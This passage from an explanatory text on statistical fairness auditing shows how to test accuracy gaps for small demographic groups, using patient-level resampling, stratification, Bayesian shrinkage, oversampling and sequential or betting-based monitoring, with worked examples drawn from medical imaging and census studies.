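The usual remedy is to resample people instead of records. The auditor draws people with replacement and includes all of a person's records each time that person is drawn. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this 2,000 times to calculate a confidence interval. Because each patient's images stay together, the interval reflects how much those images resemble each other. In the simulations in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, resampling single records gave valid intervals only if the differences between subjects were negligible, while resampling whole subjects kept coverage near or above 95%.

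This method needs a reasonable number of people. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the related formulas. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that use those formulas at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. For a group of 12 people, it is safer to choose one photograph of each person at random and apply Fisher's test to the 12 results.

The auditor also has to know which records come from the same person. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* could not link images to patients, so it counted each image as a separate observation and could not correct for repeated images of the same patient.

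Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, tested how much the choice of unit matters in medical imaging. They built 133 classifiers on top of existing image-recognition networks, 117 of them for chest X-rays, and examined gaps between patient groups in false positive rate, sensitivity and AUROC. The AUROC, or AUC, here measures how well a classifier ranks images with the finding above images without it, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

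To check the tests, they shuffled the recorded race among patients, keeping each patient's images together, so that the race groups differed only by chance. They did this 100 times for 26 of the chest X-ray classifiers and tested the gap between the best and worst groups each time. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time on the shuffled data.

| Measure | p < 0.05 when counting images | p < 0.05 when resampling patients |
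|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | 52.0% | 5.2% |

An auditor who counted images would therefore have reported a race gap in the false positive rate about half the time when only chance separated the groups. The false positive rate is probably affected most because most X-rays lack any given finding, so each patient contributes more images to it than to sensitivity. With the real groups, the gap expected by chance in the false positive rate was typically 2.1 times as large when patients were resampled instead of images, so counting images overstated the amount of independent data more than fourfold.

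### A gap that comes from age

A real accuracy gap can also come from something other than the attribute under test. Suppose the classifier in the example audit is wrong about 16 of the 80 people in the second-largest race group and 24 of the 240 in the largest. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.030. The auditor then separates the results by age.

| | Errors in the largest group | Errors in the second-largest group |
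|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 4 of 160 (2.5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 65 and over | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Total | 24 of 240 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

The classifier is much worse for older people, who make up three quarters of the second-largest race group but only a third of the largest. Among people of similar age, the race groups have nearly the same error rates. Age is a confounder because it is related to both race and accuracy.

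A stratified test compares the groups only within each age band. The classifier made 5 errors among the 180 younger people, and the second-largest group's expected share by chance is 5 × 20 / 180, or 0.6. It made 35 errors among the 140 older people, and the group's expected share is 35 × 60 / 140, or 15. The group's expected total is therefore 15.6 errors, and the observed total is 16. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test divides the difference between these totals by its standard deviation and gives a p-value of 0.87.

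The auditor can also estimate the gap that would remain if both groups had the same age mix. If two thirds of the second-largest group were under 65, as in the largest group, its accuracy would be 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 75%, or 88.3%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 1.7.

Stratifying by several attributes soon leaves too few people in each stratum. The 12 people in the smallest race group average only 3 per age band, and a stratum that contains only one race group contributes nothing to the comparison. Regression avoids this by assuming a simpler pattern. A logistic regression, for example, might take the form

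log odds of an error = a + b × race group + c × age + d × hospital

where b measures the race gap between people of the same age at the same hospital. The price is an assumption that race changes the log odds by the same amount at every age and hospital, unless the auditor adds terms to let it vary. With few people, the data can rarely show whether that assumption is true.

### Differences in prevalence and labels

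A classifier's accuracy can differ between two groups even if its error rates are the same in both, because the condition is more common in one group. The classifier in the first confusion matrix had a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, and was 88% accurate in a group where 10% of people had the condition. In a group where 40% had it, the same error rates would give 82% accuracy.

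Poor labels can have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier is truly 90% accurate for two groups, but 10% of the recorded answers in one group are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy in that group will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, because a wrong prediction counts as correct when it matches a wrong record. No test on the recorded answers alone can distinguish this from a real 8-point gap.

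A classifier can also learn a difference in prevalence that comes from how researchers recruited people. Sudha and Murali used results from a dyslexia screening game for Spanish speakers. In their training data, 25.4% of native speakers had dyslexia, compared with 5.4% of the others. They attribute this difference to recruitment because one so large is implausible in the population. Among people without dyslexia, a classifier that used demographic data as well as the game results wrongly flagged 30.1% of native speakers and 2.5% of the others. With only the game results, the rates were 13.5% and 9.3%.

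The classifier did flag native speakers far more often, so the 28-point gap was real. But much of the gap arose because the classifier used language background as a shortcut, which also made it look better overall. Its AUC was 0.84 with the demographic data and 0.74 without.

### When a good model should have unequal accuracy

Even the best possible model would usually perform better for some groups than others, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They consider a model that gives the exact probability of a "yes" for any set of recorded facts about a person. Its accuracy still depends on how well those facts predict the outcome. If half of one group have a 10% chance of repaying a loan and the other half have a 90% chance, the model will be correct for 90% of them. If everyone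 in another group has a 60% chance, no model using only those facts can be correct for more than 60% of them.

Pfohl and colleagues work out which comparisons would remove such gaps, depending on how the groups differ:

- Under covariate shift, the groups have different recorded facts, but the same facts imply the same risk in every group. Comparing people with the same facts removes the gap if the model does not use group membership.
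- Under label shift, the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Comparing people with the same true answer removes the gap, again if the model does not use group membership. Error rates are then equal even though accuracy is not.
- Under outcome shift, the same facts imply different risks in different groups. Neither comparison generally removes the gap, and the best model has to take group membership into account.

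An auditor should expect a good model to have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups only in special cases, such as label shift. For an ideal model that uses group membership, the remaining gaps come from differences in how risk is distributed within each group. These gaps disappear when the auditor compares people with the same risk score.

In US census data, recorded facts explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded facts had different chances of having public insurance across groups.

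All this assumes that the data represent the people the model will serve. If the data leave out some people in a biased way, both the ordinary and the adjusted comparisons may be invalid without an assumption about how the bias arose.

### What adjustment can hide

The main objection to adjustment is that it can remove part of a disparity that matters. In the example with the two age bands, adjusting for age makes the race gap almost disappear, but the classifier still misclassifies one in five people in the second-largest group. If each error means a refused loan, members of that group are wrongly refused twice as often, whatever the explanation.

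The factor being adjusted for may be part of the injustice. Suppose patients of one race more often attend a hospital with old scanners, and a classifier makes more mistakes on that hospital's images. Comparing patients within each hospital would remove the gap from the results, even though unequal access to good scanners helps cause it.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjustment can also make a bad classifier look acceptable. If a classifier does not use group membership, it makes the same prediction for any two people with the same recorded facts. Under covariate shift, those two people also have the same risk, so the expected accuracy gap between them is zero even if the classifier is terrible. For example, if a developer trained the classifier on too few older people, adjusting for age would hide the resulting harm to a group with many older members.

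Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons alongside unadjusted ones, and basing the adjustments on what is known about how the data arose. The unadjusted gap shows which group the classifier gets wrong more often, and the adjusted gap helps an auditor find out why. A regulator deciding whether a group needs protection should not accept the adjusted gap in place of the unadjusted one.

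### Race gaps across hospitals and within them

A medical imaging study by Lotfinia and colleagues shows how much these choices can change an audit's conclusions. It tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine image-recognition networks with 13 findings. Two of the hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess and Stanford, recorded race. The researchers compared the highest and lowest values among the race groups, resampled patients to estimate the gap expected by chance, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of tests.

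| Race gap | Both hospitals together | Beth Israel Deaconess | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: significant gaps | 117 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap | 21.0 points | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median gap expected by chance | 3.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| AUROC: significant gaps | 40 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
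| Median gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |

The false positive rate depends on the threshold above which a classifier flags an image, while AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks images. Each classifier used one threshold for everyone, set to catch 80% of the images with the finding in a separate set of patients. If one group's scores are generally lower, the shared threshold will give that group fewer false positives but more missed findings.

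At Beth Israel Deaconess, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the classifiers typically flagged 13% of the X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients. They also detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% in white patients, so the lower false positive rate did not mean that they worked better for Hispanic or Latino patients.

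Training the underlying networks on race-balanced images did not remove the gaps in false positive rates. Even an untrained network with random settings produced gaps of about the same size. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that developers examine the threshold first, although they did not test whether changing it would help.

They found a similar contrast in nine published studies. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were statistically significant, but at most 1 of 34 gaps in AUROC was. Most of these calculations counted images rather than patients because the original patient records were not public. After a rough adjustment for repeated images, 16 of the 21 error-rate gaps in chest X-ray studies remained significant.

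Age confounds the comparison by insurance. Among people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, 81% of X-rays came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with only 28% among people on Medicaid, which is for people with low incomes. Within hospitals, the insurance gap in the false positive rate was significant for 116 classifiers, with a median of 8.9 points against 2.0 expected by chance. Within both hospitals and age bands, it was significant for only 18, with a median of 6.3 points against 5.4 expected by chance. Age explains much of the original gap, but dividing patients by age also made the groups smaller, so the remaining gap was harder to detect.

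Smaller groups also complicate the result for race and AUROC. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a race gap in a combined test set can actually be a gap between hospitals. The Stanford results fit that conclusion, since the median AUROC gap there fell almost to the level expected by chance. At Beth Israel Deaconess, however, the median gap was as large as in the combined data, though the smaller number of patients made it harder to establish.

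For each test, the researchers therefore report a critical value, roughly the smallest gap that would have been significant before correcting for the number of tests. It is the average gap expected by chance plus 1.645 standard deviations. For race and AUROC, the median critical value was 0.082 at Beth Israel Deaconess and 0.065 at Stanford. When the researchers averaged the gaps within strata of hospital, age and X-ray view, the median critical value rose to 0.143. None of the AUROC gaps was significant in that analysis.

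A further experiment roughly indicates the test's power. After shuffling race among patients, the researchers added random noise to the smallest race group's scores to worsen their ranking. The test gave a p-value below 0.05 only 25% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. These tests used patients from both hospitals and no correction, so the power within one hospital was probably lower.

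The skin and retinal images had the same limitation. None of the 56 AUROC gaps was significant, but the median critical values for skin type, race and ethnicity ranged from 0.074 to 0.097. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference "has not been shown to be absent" and recommend equivalence tests with more patients.

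## Estimating accuracy in small groups with information from other groups

An auditor who cannot find more people from a small group can still use results from other groups. The auditor can merge the small group with others, or let their results influence its estimate. Both methods assume that the groups are alike in some respect, and if that assumption is wrong, they can hide the accuracy gap the auditor is looking for.

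### Merging categories

Auditors often drop tiny groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024). The Parkinson's and prior authorization studies, for example, used merged groups when comparing White with non-White participants.

Merging the four smaller race groups in the example audit gives 160 people to compare with the largest group's 240. If the largest group again has 24 errors, the merged group's error rate is significantly higher by Fisher's test at the 0.05 level if it has at least 27 errors. For the smallest group, which has 12 people, the threshold is 4 errors. The table shows the power of each test when the largest group's true accuracy is 90%.

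| True accuracy in the smaller groups | Power with the group of 12 alone | Power with the merged 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in all four | 21% | 86% |
| 60% in the smallest, 90% in the other three | 77% | 5% |

In the first row, merging raises the test's power from low to high. In the second, 12 people have a 30-point gap, but the merged group of 160 has a true accuracy of about 88%, a gap of 2 points, which the test almost never detects.

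This happens with real categories. US health records often code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) compared risk scores across 26 narrower groups, using 418,000 emergency department visits. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the differences within a broad category in this study were often larger than the differences between categories.

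A gap in a merged group is also hard to act on. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in which the models failed the four-fifths rule only for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". These patients made up less than 6% of the 112,077 in the study, and some may have been recorded that way by mistake, so it is unclear which patients the models treated differently.

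*Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths* merged race groups into categories such as "Minorities" to see whether the gaps in performance would shrink. The models did not change, so a smaller gap would not have meant better predictions for anyone. An auditor should merge groups only if there is reason to expect similar accuracy across them, decide this before seeing the results, and still publish the counts for each original group.

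### A prior for the group of 12

Bayesian estimation keeps the group separate but combines its results with a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies were plausible before the audit. For a right-or-wrong result, the usual choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. Its density at accuracy θ is proportional to

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

The probability of 9 correct and 3 wrong predictions is proportional to θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³. Multiplying this by the beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* gives another beta distribution, with parameters *a* + 9 and *b* + 3. The prior therefore acts like extra data with *a* correct predictions and *b* wrong ones, and the mean of the new distribution is (*a* + 9) / (*a* + *b* + 12).

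The table applies each of two priors to the smallest and the largest race groups. Under the flat prior, with a = b = 1, all accuracies are equally plausible. The informed prior, with a = 18 and b = 2, has a mean of 90% and as much weight as data from 20 people. If the prior is right, a 95% credible interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability.

| Prior | Estimate for the smallest group | 95% credible interval | Probability that its accuracy is below the largest group's |
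|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 71.4% | 46.2% to 90.9% | 96% |
| Informed | 84.4% | 70.2% to 94.5% | 80% |

People often mistake a p-value for the kind of probability in the last column. But that probability depends heavily on the prior, because 12 people provide too little data to outweigh it. With 240 people, the two priors give estimates of 89.7% and 90.0%.

The informed prior assumes that the small group probably resembles the others, which is what the analysis is supposed to test. The flat prior can also bias the comparison. It adds one correct and one wrong prediction to each group, which pulls estimates towards 50%, most strongly in small groups. If true accuracy were 90% in both groups, the average estimates would be 84.3% for the group of 12 and 89.7% for the group of 240, and the prior would account for the entire gap of about 5 points.

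### Adding cases without known answers

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, tested the flat prior on six datasets, including COMPAS and US census records. They treated the accuracy gap in each full test set as the truth, then estimated it from 10 randomly chosen people whose true labels were known. They repeated this 100 times for each of ten comparisons by race, sex or age.

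For a neural network classifier, the average error across the ten comparisons was 24.5 percentage points with raw accuracies and 18.6 with the flat prior. For race in the census data, however, the prior raised the error from 16.5 to 18.5 points. The prior's pull towards 50% probably explains this, because the smaller race group had only one or two people on average in a sample of 10.

Ji and colleagues' main method also uses people whose true answers are unknown. Many classifiers give each prediction a score, such as an 80% chance that the answer is yes. If the scores were reliable, an auditor could estimate accuracy by averaging the stated chances that the predictions are right. Scores are often unreliable, so the method first uses the people with known answers to correct them, with a separate correction curve for each group. It assumes that the curves come from a common distribution, so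 data from the other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few known answers.

With the same 10 known answers, this reduced the average error to 5.8 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra cases. However, if the correction curves have the wrong shape, adding cases without known answers won't remove the resulting error. The credible intervals also tended to be too narrow as the number of known answers grew, so an auditor should not treat them as a reliable test.

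### Pulling estimates towards a common value

In a multilevel model, the data determine how strong the prior is. The model assumes that the groups' true accuracies vary around a common value, and it estimates both that value and the amount of variation. The estimate for one group is

estimate = w × measured accuracy + (1 − w) × common value

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across groups and s is the standard deviation of the group's measured accuracy due to chance. A large group has a small s, so w is close to 1 and its estimate hardly moves. A small group's estimate moves much further. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

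Suppose the classifier is right for 72 of 80, 36 of 40 and 25 of 28 people in the three middle race groups of the example audit. Its accuracy over all 400 people is then 89.5%, which serves as the common value. For the smallest group, s is 8.9 points. The table shows how much the estimates depend on τ.

| Variation in true accuracy (τ) | Weight on the 9 of 12 | Estimate for the smallest group | Estimate for the largest group | Gap |
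|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0 points |
| 2 points | 5% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 1.0 points |
| 5 points | 24% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 3.9 points |
| 10 points | 56% | 81.4% | 90.0% | 8.6 points |

Five groups provide little information about τ. One method that Herlihy and colleagues tested estimates it with the same kind of subtraction that Lum and colleagues use to correct the variance across groups. With these counts, the result is negative and is set to zero, so all five groups get the same accuracy estimate, 89.5%, and the 15-point gap disappears. Even if the classifier had been right for only 8 of the 12 people, this method would estimate the group's accuracy at about 86%.

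### When shrinkage hides a real gap

Shrinkage biases the estimate most for the group whose accuracy differs most from the rest, which may be the group that most needs protection. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of the two estimates for a group of 12, assuming τ is 5 points and the common value is 89.5%.

| True accuracy in the group of 12 | Typical error of measured accuracy | Typical error after shrinkage |
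|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 8.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 75% | 12.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 60% | 14.1 points | 22.6 points |

If true accuracies vary by about 5 points, most groups are near the top row, and shrinkage halves the typical error over all groups of this size, from 8.9 points to 4.4. This is the main argument for it. But a group whose true accuracy is 60% gets an average estimate of about 82%, and the lower average error across groups doesn't help the people in that group.

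*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shrinkage method but acknowledges that it is "biased towards *less disparity*" and could make a classifier look fairer than it is. The paper recommends examining confidence intervals as well as estimates. An auditor can also publish the measured accuracy beside the shrunken estimate, and should not certify a classifier just because shrinkage has closed a gap between groups.

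Changing the value towards which the estimates shrink answers the objection better. The model can predict each group's accuracy from information such as the quality of the group's recordings or the results of an earlier audit. If the predicted accuracy for the smallest group is 80%, the estimate with a τ of 5 points becomes 0.24 × 75% + 0.76 × 80%, or 78.8%, instead of 86.0%. A poor predictor would still mislead the auditor.

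Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much such predictors help. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a sample of 10% of the questions, about 27 for each type. Shrinking the estimates towards a single common value barely reduced the error. The error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points when they used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and the grouping of the tasks into five benchmarks. The study covered types of task rather than groups of people, and an auditor may have no equally good predictor for a demographic group.

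### Borrowing across intersections and organisations

Shrinkage is more useful when an audit has many overlapping categories. Herlihy and colleagues drew test sets of 5,000 patients from US hospital records and divided them by race, sex and age into 32 subgroups. A typical test set had 620 women over 80 but only 6 Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the subgroups had fewer than 25 people.

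The method estimates a subgroup's accuracy as the sum of separate effects for race, sex, age and some clinical characteristics, plus a term for that subgroup alone. A penalty keeps most of these effects small unless the data support them. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 therefore also draws on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. If the classifier is less accurate for them only because of the combination of race, sex and age, only the subgroup's own term can capture the difference, and six people rarely provide enough evidence for that.

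Across 20 such test sets, the method gave much more accurate estimates than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. But that rate is an average over all the subgroups, so the intervals could miss the true value more often for an unusual subgroup.

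SureMap uses a similar sum of effects. It chooses how strongly to shrink each kind of effect using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for estimating the error of the shrunken values without held-out data. It can also combine results from several organisations that use the same classifier on different people.

Khodak and colleagues trained a classifier on California census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in the other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, borrowing information from the other states roughly halved the estimation error in a typical state compared with averaging each group separately. The error fell in all but two of the 50 states and territories. In a speech recognition test with recordings divided into 20 sets, the method reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. Data from even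 one other organisation would help, since the method outperformed all the single-source methods with only two sources.

The organisations need to share only each group's average result and size, plus an estimate of how much individual results vary. This protects privacy better than sharing individual records, but it still reveals a person's result if they are the only member of their group.

### Groups too small to show a violation

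*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, combines a large-sample test with a Bayesian one. It tests positive prediction rates, not accuracy, and compares each subgroup with everyone else.

The method divides people into four cells by whether they belong to the subgroup and whether their prediction is positive or negative. If every cell has at least 30 people, it uses a Wald test, which relies on the same normal approximation as the Wald interval. Otherwise it uses the Bayesian test. If 10% of a subgroup receive positive predictions, the subgroup therefore needs about 300 members to qualify for the Wald test.

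The Bayesian test uses a Dirichlet-multinomial model, which extends the beta prior from two outcomes to four. The default flat prior adds one person to each cell. The auditor draws many sets of four probabilities from the resulting distribution, calculates the gap for each set and takes the middle 95% of the gaps. If this interval excludes zero, the result counts as a violation.

The switch matters for very small subgroups. In US census data, the Wald interval for a subgroup of two girls under 18 ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which would have indicated a violation with great precision, while the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. For 12 Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65, the Bayesian interval was −17.6 to 17.6 points with the flat prior and −19.6 to 5.2 points with one based on the training data, so the prior still mattered at that size.

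The paper supports the threshold of 30 by counting the violations found in the census data over 20 random splits and all subgroups. The total fell from 1,159 with a threshold of 1 to 1,097 with a threshold of 20, and hardly changed at higher thresholds. This stability does not show that the violations are real. The algorithm also applies the same alpha to every subgroup, so an auditor who tests many of them still has to consider correcting for multiple comparisons.

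A chart in the paper shows how many negative predictions a subgroup needs for the test to detect that the classifier disadvantages it. The table lists the cases described in the text.

| Share of negative predictions overall | Smallest result that shows a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 negative out of 10 |
| 40% | 8 negative out of 10 |
| 50% | 9 negative out of 10 |
| 90% | 35 negative out of 35 |

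In the last row, if each person has a 90% chance of a negative prediction, the probability that all 35 receive one is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the threshold for each tail of a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. With fewer than 35 people, a classifier cannot fail the test even if it gives everyone in the subgroup a negative prediction.

The paper's general theorem also covers measures such as accuracy, but its experiments test only positive predictions and true positive rates. By the same arithmetic, if a classifier is 90% accurate overall, a group needs about 35 people, all classified correctly, before an auditor can show that the classifier is more accurate for them. Showing that it is less accurate takes fewer people, because errors are rare. A different prior or test can remove these limits only if it uses information from elsewhere.

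### Testing more people from the small group

Oversampling means deliberately testing more people from a small group than its share of the population would give. It does not require assuming that groups are alike. Adding 55 people to the group of 12 would bring it to the 67 that the sample-size formula requires to detect a 15-point gap.

The auditor then has to weight the results to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose the classifier is 75% accurate on the 67 people and its results on the other 388 are the same as before. The unweighted accuracy is 87.7%, but if the small group makes up 3% of the population, the correct figure is 0.97 × 89.9% + 0.03 × 75%, or 89.5%. Comparisons between groups don't need these weights if the auditor samples at random within each group.

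Random selection matters because the easiest people to recruit are often those who have complained or volunteered. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with ratings of chatbot responses, selecting the responses users had rejected about twice as often as they selected the others. The estimates were too low, and larger samples did not correct them. The confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong values and contained the true value much less often than they should have.

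Oversampling also places more of the burden on the small group. In a town of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 3% of the population has 300 members. Testing 67 of them means approaching more than one in five, compared with one in 25 when testing 240 people from a group that makes up 60%. The people approached may have to give up time, undergo a medical examination to establish the true answer, or disclose their race to an organisation they have reason to distrust.

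The privacy risk is greater too. A table that divides 67 people by sex, education and age has many cells with only two or three people, whom neighbours or employers might recognise. The auditor can choose to publish only broader totals, but still has to keep the detailed records to check for gaps within the group. A regulator that requires oversampling should therefore limit how long the auditor keeps the records, forbid other uses, and pay participants for their time. It should also let members of the group help decide whether the information is worth the intrusion.

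## Monitoring a gap that was not significant

Sometimes nobody can find more people from a small group before a decision is due. In the example audit, the developer might then propose releasing the classifier, continuing to check its results for the smallest race group, and fixing the accuracy gap if it turns out to be real.

### The argument for monitoring

The argument for this compromise has three premises:

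- The audit's confidence interval still includes gaps that would harm people.
- Using the classifier will supply the data that the audit lacked.
- Checking those data costs less than missing a harmful gap.

The first premise is true of the example audit, where the interval for the gap ran from −2 to 43 points, but it is also true of almost every small group, including groups for which the classifier seemed to work well. If the classifier had been right for 11 of the 12 people, the interval would still have reached 26 points. An auditor should therefore choose which groups to monitor by the width of the interval and the harm an error does, not by the size of the measured gap. Otherwise, a group whose 12 people happened to be easy cases will get no further checks.

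The second premise fails more often. A prediction becomes useful data only when someone learns the true answer, which can take a long time. ProPublica needed two years of later criminal records to judge each COMPAS score. If the developer updates the classifier in the meantime, the answers that arrive show how accurate the old version was.

Some outcomes are never observed. A lender, for example, learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the classifier wrongly refuses many creditworthy members of the smallest group, none of those errors will appear in the lender's records. The lender can find them only by approving a random sample of the applicants the classifier would refuse.

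The records may also lack people's race. Anterior, for example, had it for only 13% of cases. The smallest group in the example audit makes up 3% of the test set, so adding 36 of its members would require about 1,200 new cases with known answers. If only 13% of the records included race, it would require about 9,200.

The third premise leaves out the harm done while the evidence accumulates. If the classifier's true accuracy for the smallest group is 75%, it will be wrong about 9 of the next 36 people on average, compared with 3.6 if it were 90% accurate, as it is for the largest group. About five extra poor film recommendations would be a small harm to accept for finding the gap, but if the errors are missed cancers, the developer is testing the classifier on patients who did not agree to it.

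Monitoring then becomes an excuse to skip a test that should have come first. A safer option is to run the classifier on real cases while staff make their decisions without seeing its predictions. This supplies data at the same rate and exposes nobody to the classifier's errors, but it delays release. The argument for monitoring is therefore strong only if further testing before release is impractical, the correct answers will become known, and people can recover from the errors.

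### How much new data it takes

The table shows what would happen if new data arrived and the error rates in the example audit stayed exactly the same.

| Amount of data | Errors in the smallest group | Errors in the largest group | p-value (Fisher's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 3 of 12 | 24 of 240 | 0.125 |
| Twice as much | 6 of 24 | 48 of 480 | 0.034 |
| Three times as much | 9 of 36 | 72 of 720 | 0.010 |
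| Four times as much | 12 of 48 | 96 of 960 | 0.0031 |

With four times the data and the same measured rates, the gap would be significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten comparisons, but the measured rates will change. Even if the true gap is 15 points, a group of 48 has only a 56% chance of producing the at least 12 errors required for significance. If the true gap is smaller, the measured gap will probably shrink.

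It is better to leave the original 12 people out of the new test, because the gap was picked for looking large and pooling would carry over that exaggeration. A test on new people alone is also a single comparison chosen in advance, so the auditor can use a threshold of 0.05. At the same rates, 24 new people from the smallest group would be enough, compared with 36 if the auditor pooled the data and kept the stricter threshold.

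An apparent gap can also disappear in new data. *An Algorithm to Classify Real-World Ambulatory Status From a Wearable Device* (Popham, Burq and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that uses a smartwatch's motion sensor to tell whether the wearer is walking. The pilot study recruited 75 employees of the company that made the watch, mostly men, with an average age of 33. On the half of the pilot data kept for testing, the confidence intervals for men's and women's AUC did not overlap, which suggested a difference between the sexes. Popham and colleagues then tested the classifier on people from a second study of 1,691 participants with an average age of 54. The intervals for men and women now overlapped, and they concluded that performance did not differ meaningfully by sex, age or race.

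Chance is a plausible explanation for the gap in the small pilot, but the second study does not establish it. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality, and the two studies labeled their data differently. The pilot used step counts from an ankle sensor, while participants in the second study tagged their own activities on the watch. The researchers discarded 78% of those tags to get a cleaner set. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 against the ankle sensor and 0.83 against the tags. Errors in the tags could have hidden a real difference between the sexes, or the difference might exist only among people like the young employees. Monitoring is easier to interpret if the new data are labeled the same way as the audit data.

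### Why repeated testing produces false alarms

Retesting all the data collected so far each month increases the chance of a false positive. If the true accuracies are equal, the monthly batches are the same size and each test uses the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. These figures are for a z test in large samples, and Fisher's test would give somewhat lower ones. The figure for five tests is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because these tests share data.

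The probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis keeps rising as the auditor rechecks the p-value. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks it continuously is certain to reject the hypothesis eventually.

One remedy is alpha spending, which divides the 0.05 among the looks. The table shows four ways to do this for five looks.

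| Look | Equal shares | Halving | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0063 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.0031 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.0016 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Equal shares and halving rely on the union bound, like the Bonferroni correction. They work with any valid test, including Fisher's, and halving also works when the number of looks is unknown, because the shares never add up to more than 0.05. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds come from clinical trials. They are less strict overall because they account for the overlap in data between successive looks, but they assume large samples and a planned schedule. O'Brien–Fleming leaves most of the 0.05 for the last look, so the final test is nearly as powerful as a single test, but only a very large gap could be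 significant at an early look.

An auditor who has already divided the threshold among several groups has to divide it again among repeated tests. If the auditor in the example had tested after each of the four stages in the earlier table and divided 0.005 equally among those tests, the threshold for each would be 0.00125, and the final p-value of 0.0031 would no longer be significant.

### A test by betting

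Always-valid tests do not need a schedule. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test as a game. A sceptic who doubts that the classifier is fair starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new result before seeing it. If the two groups have the same error rate, the bets are fair and she cannot expect to profit. A large profit is therefore strong evidence that the error rates differ.

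In the simplest version, people arrive in pairs, one from each group. Let d be 1 if the classifier is wrong only about the person from the smallest group, −1 if it is wrong only about the person from the largest, and 0 if it is right or wrong about both. Each pair multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

1 + λ × d

where λ is her stake, which she has to choose before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.5, an error in the smallest group alone raises her wealth by half, and an error in the largest group alone halves it.

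The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1 / alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 0.05. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% however often the auditor looks. To see why, suppose the error rates are equal and each sceptic stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. Fair bets cannot raise the sceptics' average wealth above the 1 unit that each started with. If more than 5% of them ever reached 20, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20, or 1, because nobody's wealth can fall below zero. So at most 5% can ever reach 20.

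Chugg and colleagues let the stake adapt to earlier results. In its standard form, their rule starts with a stake of 0 and updates it after each pair:

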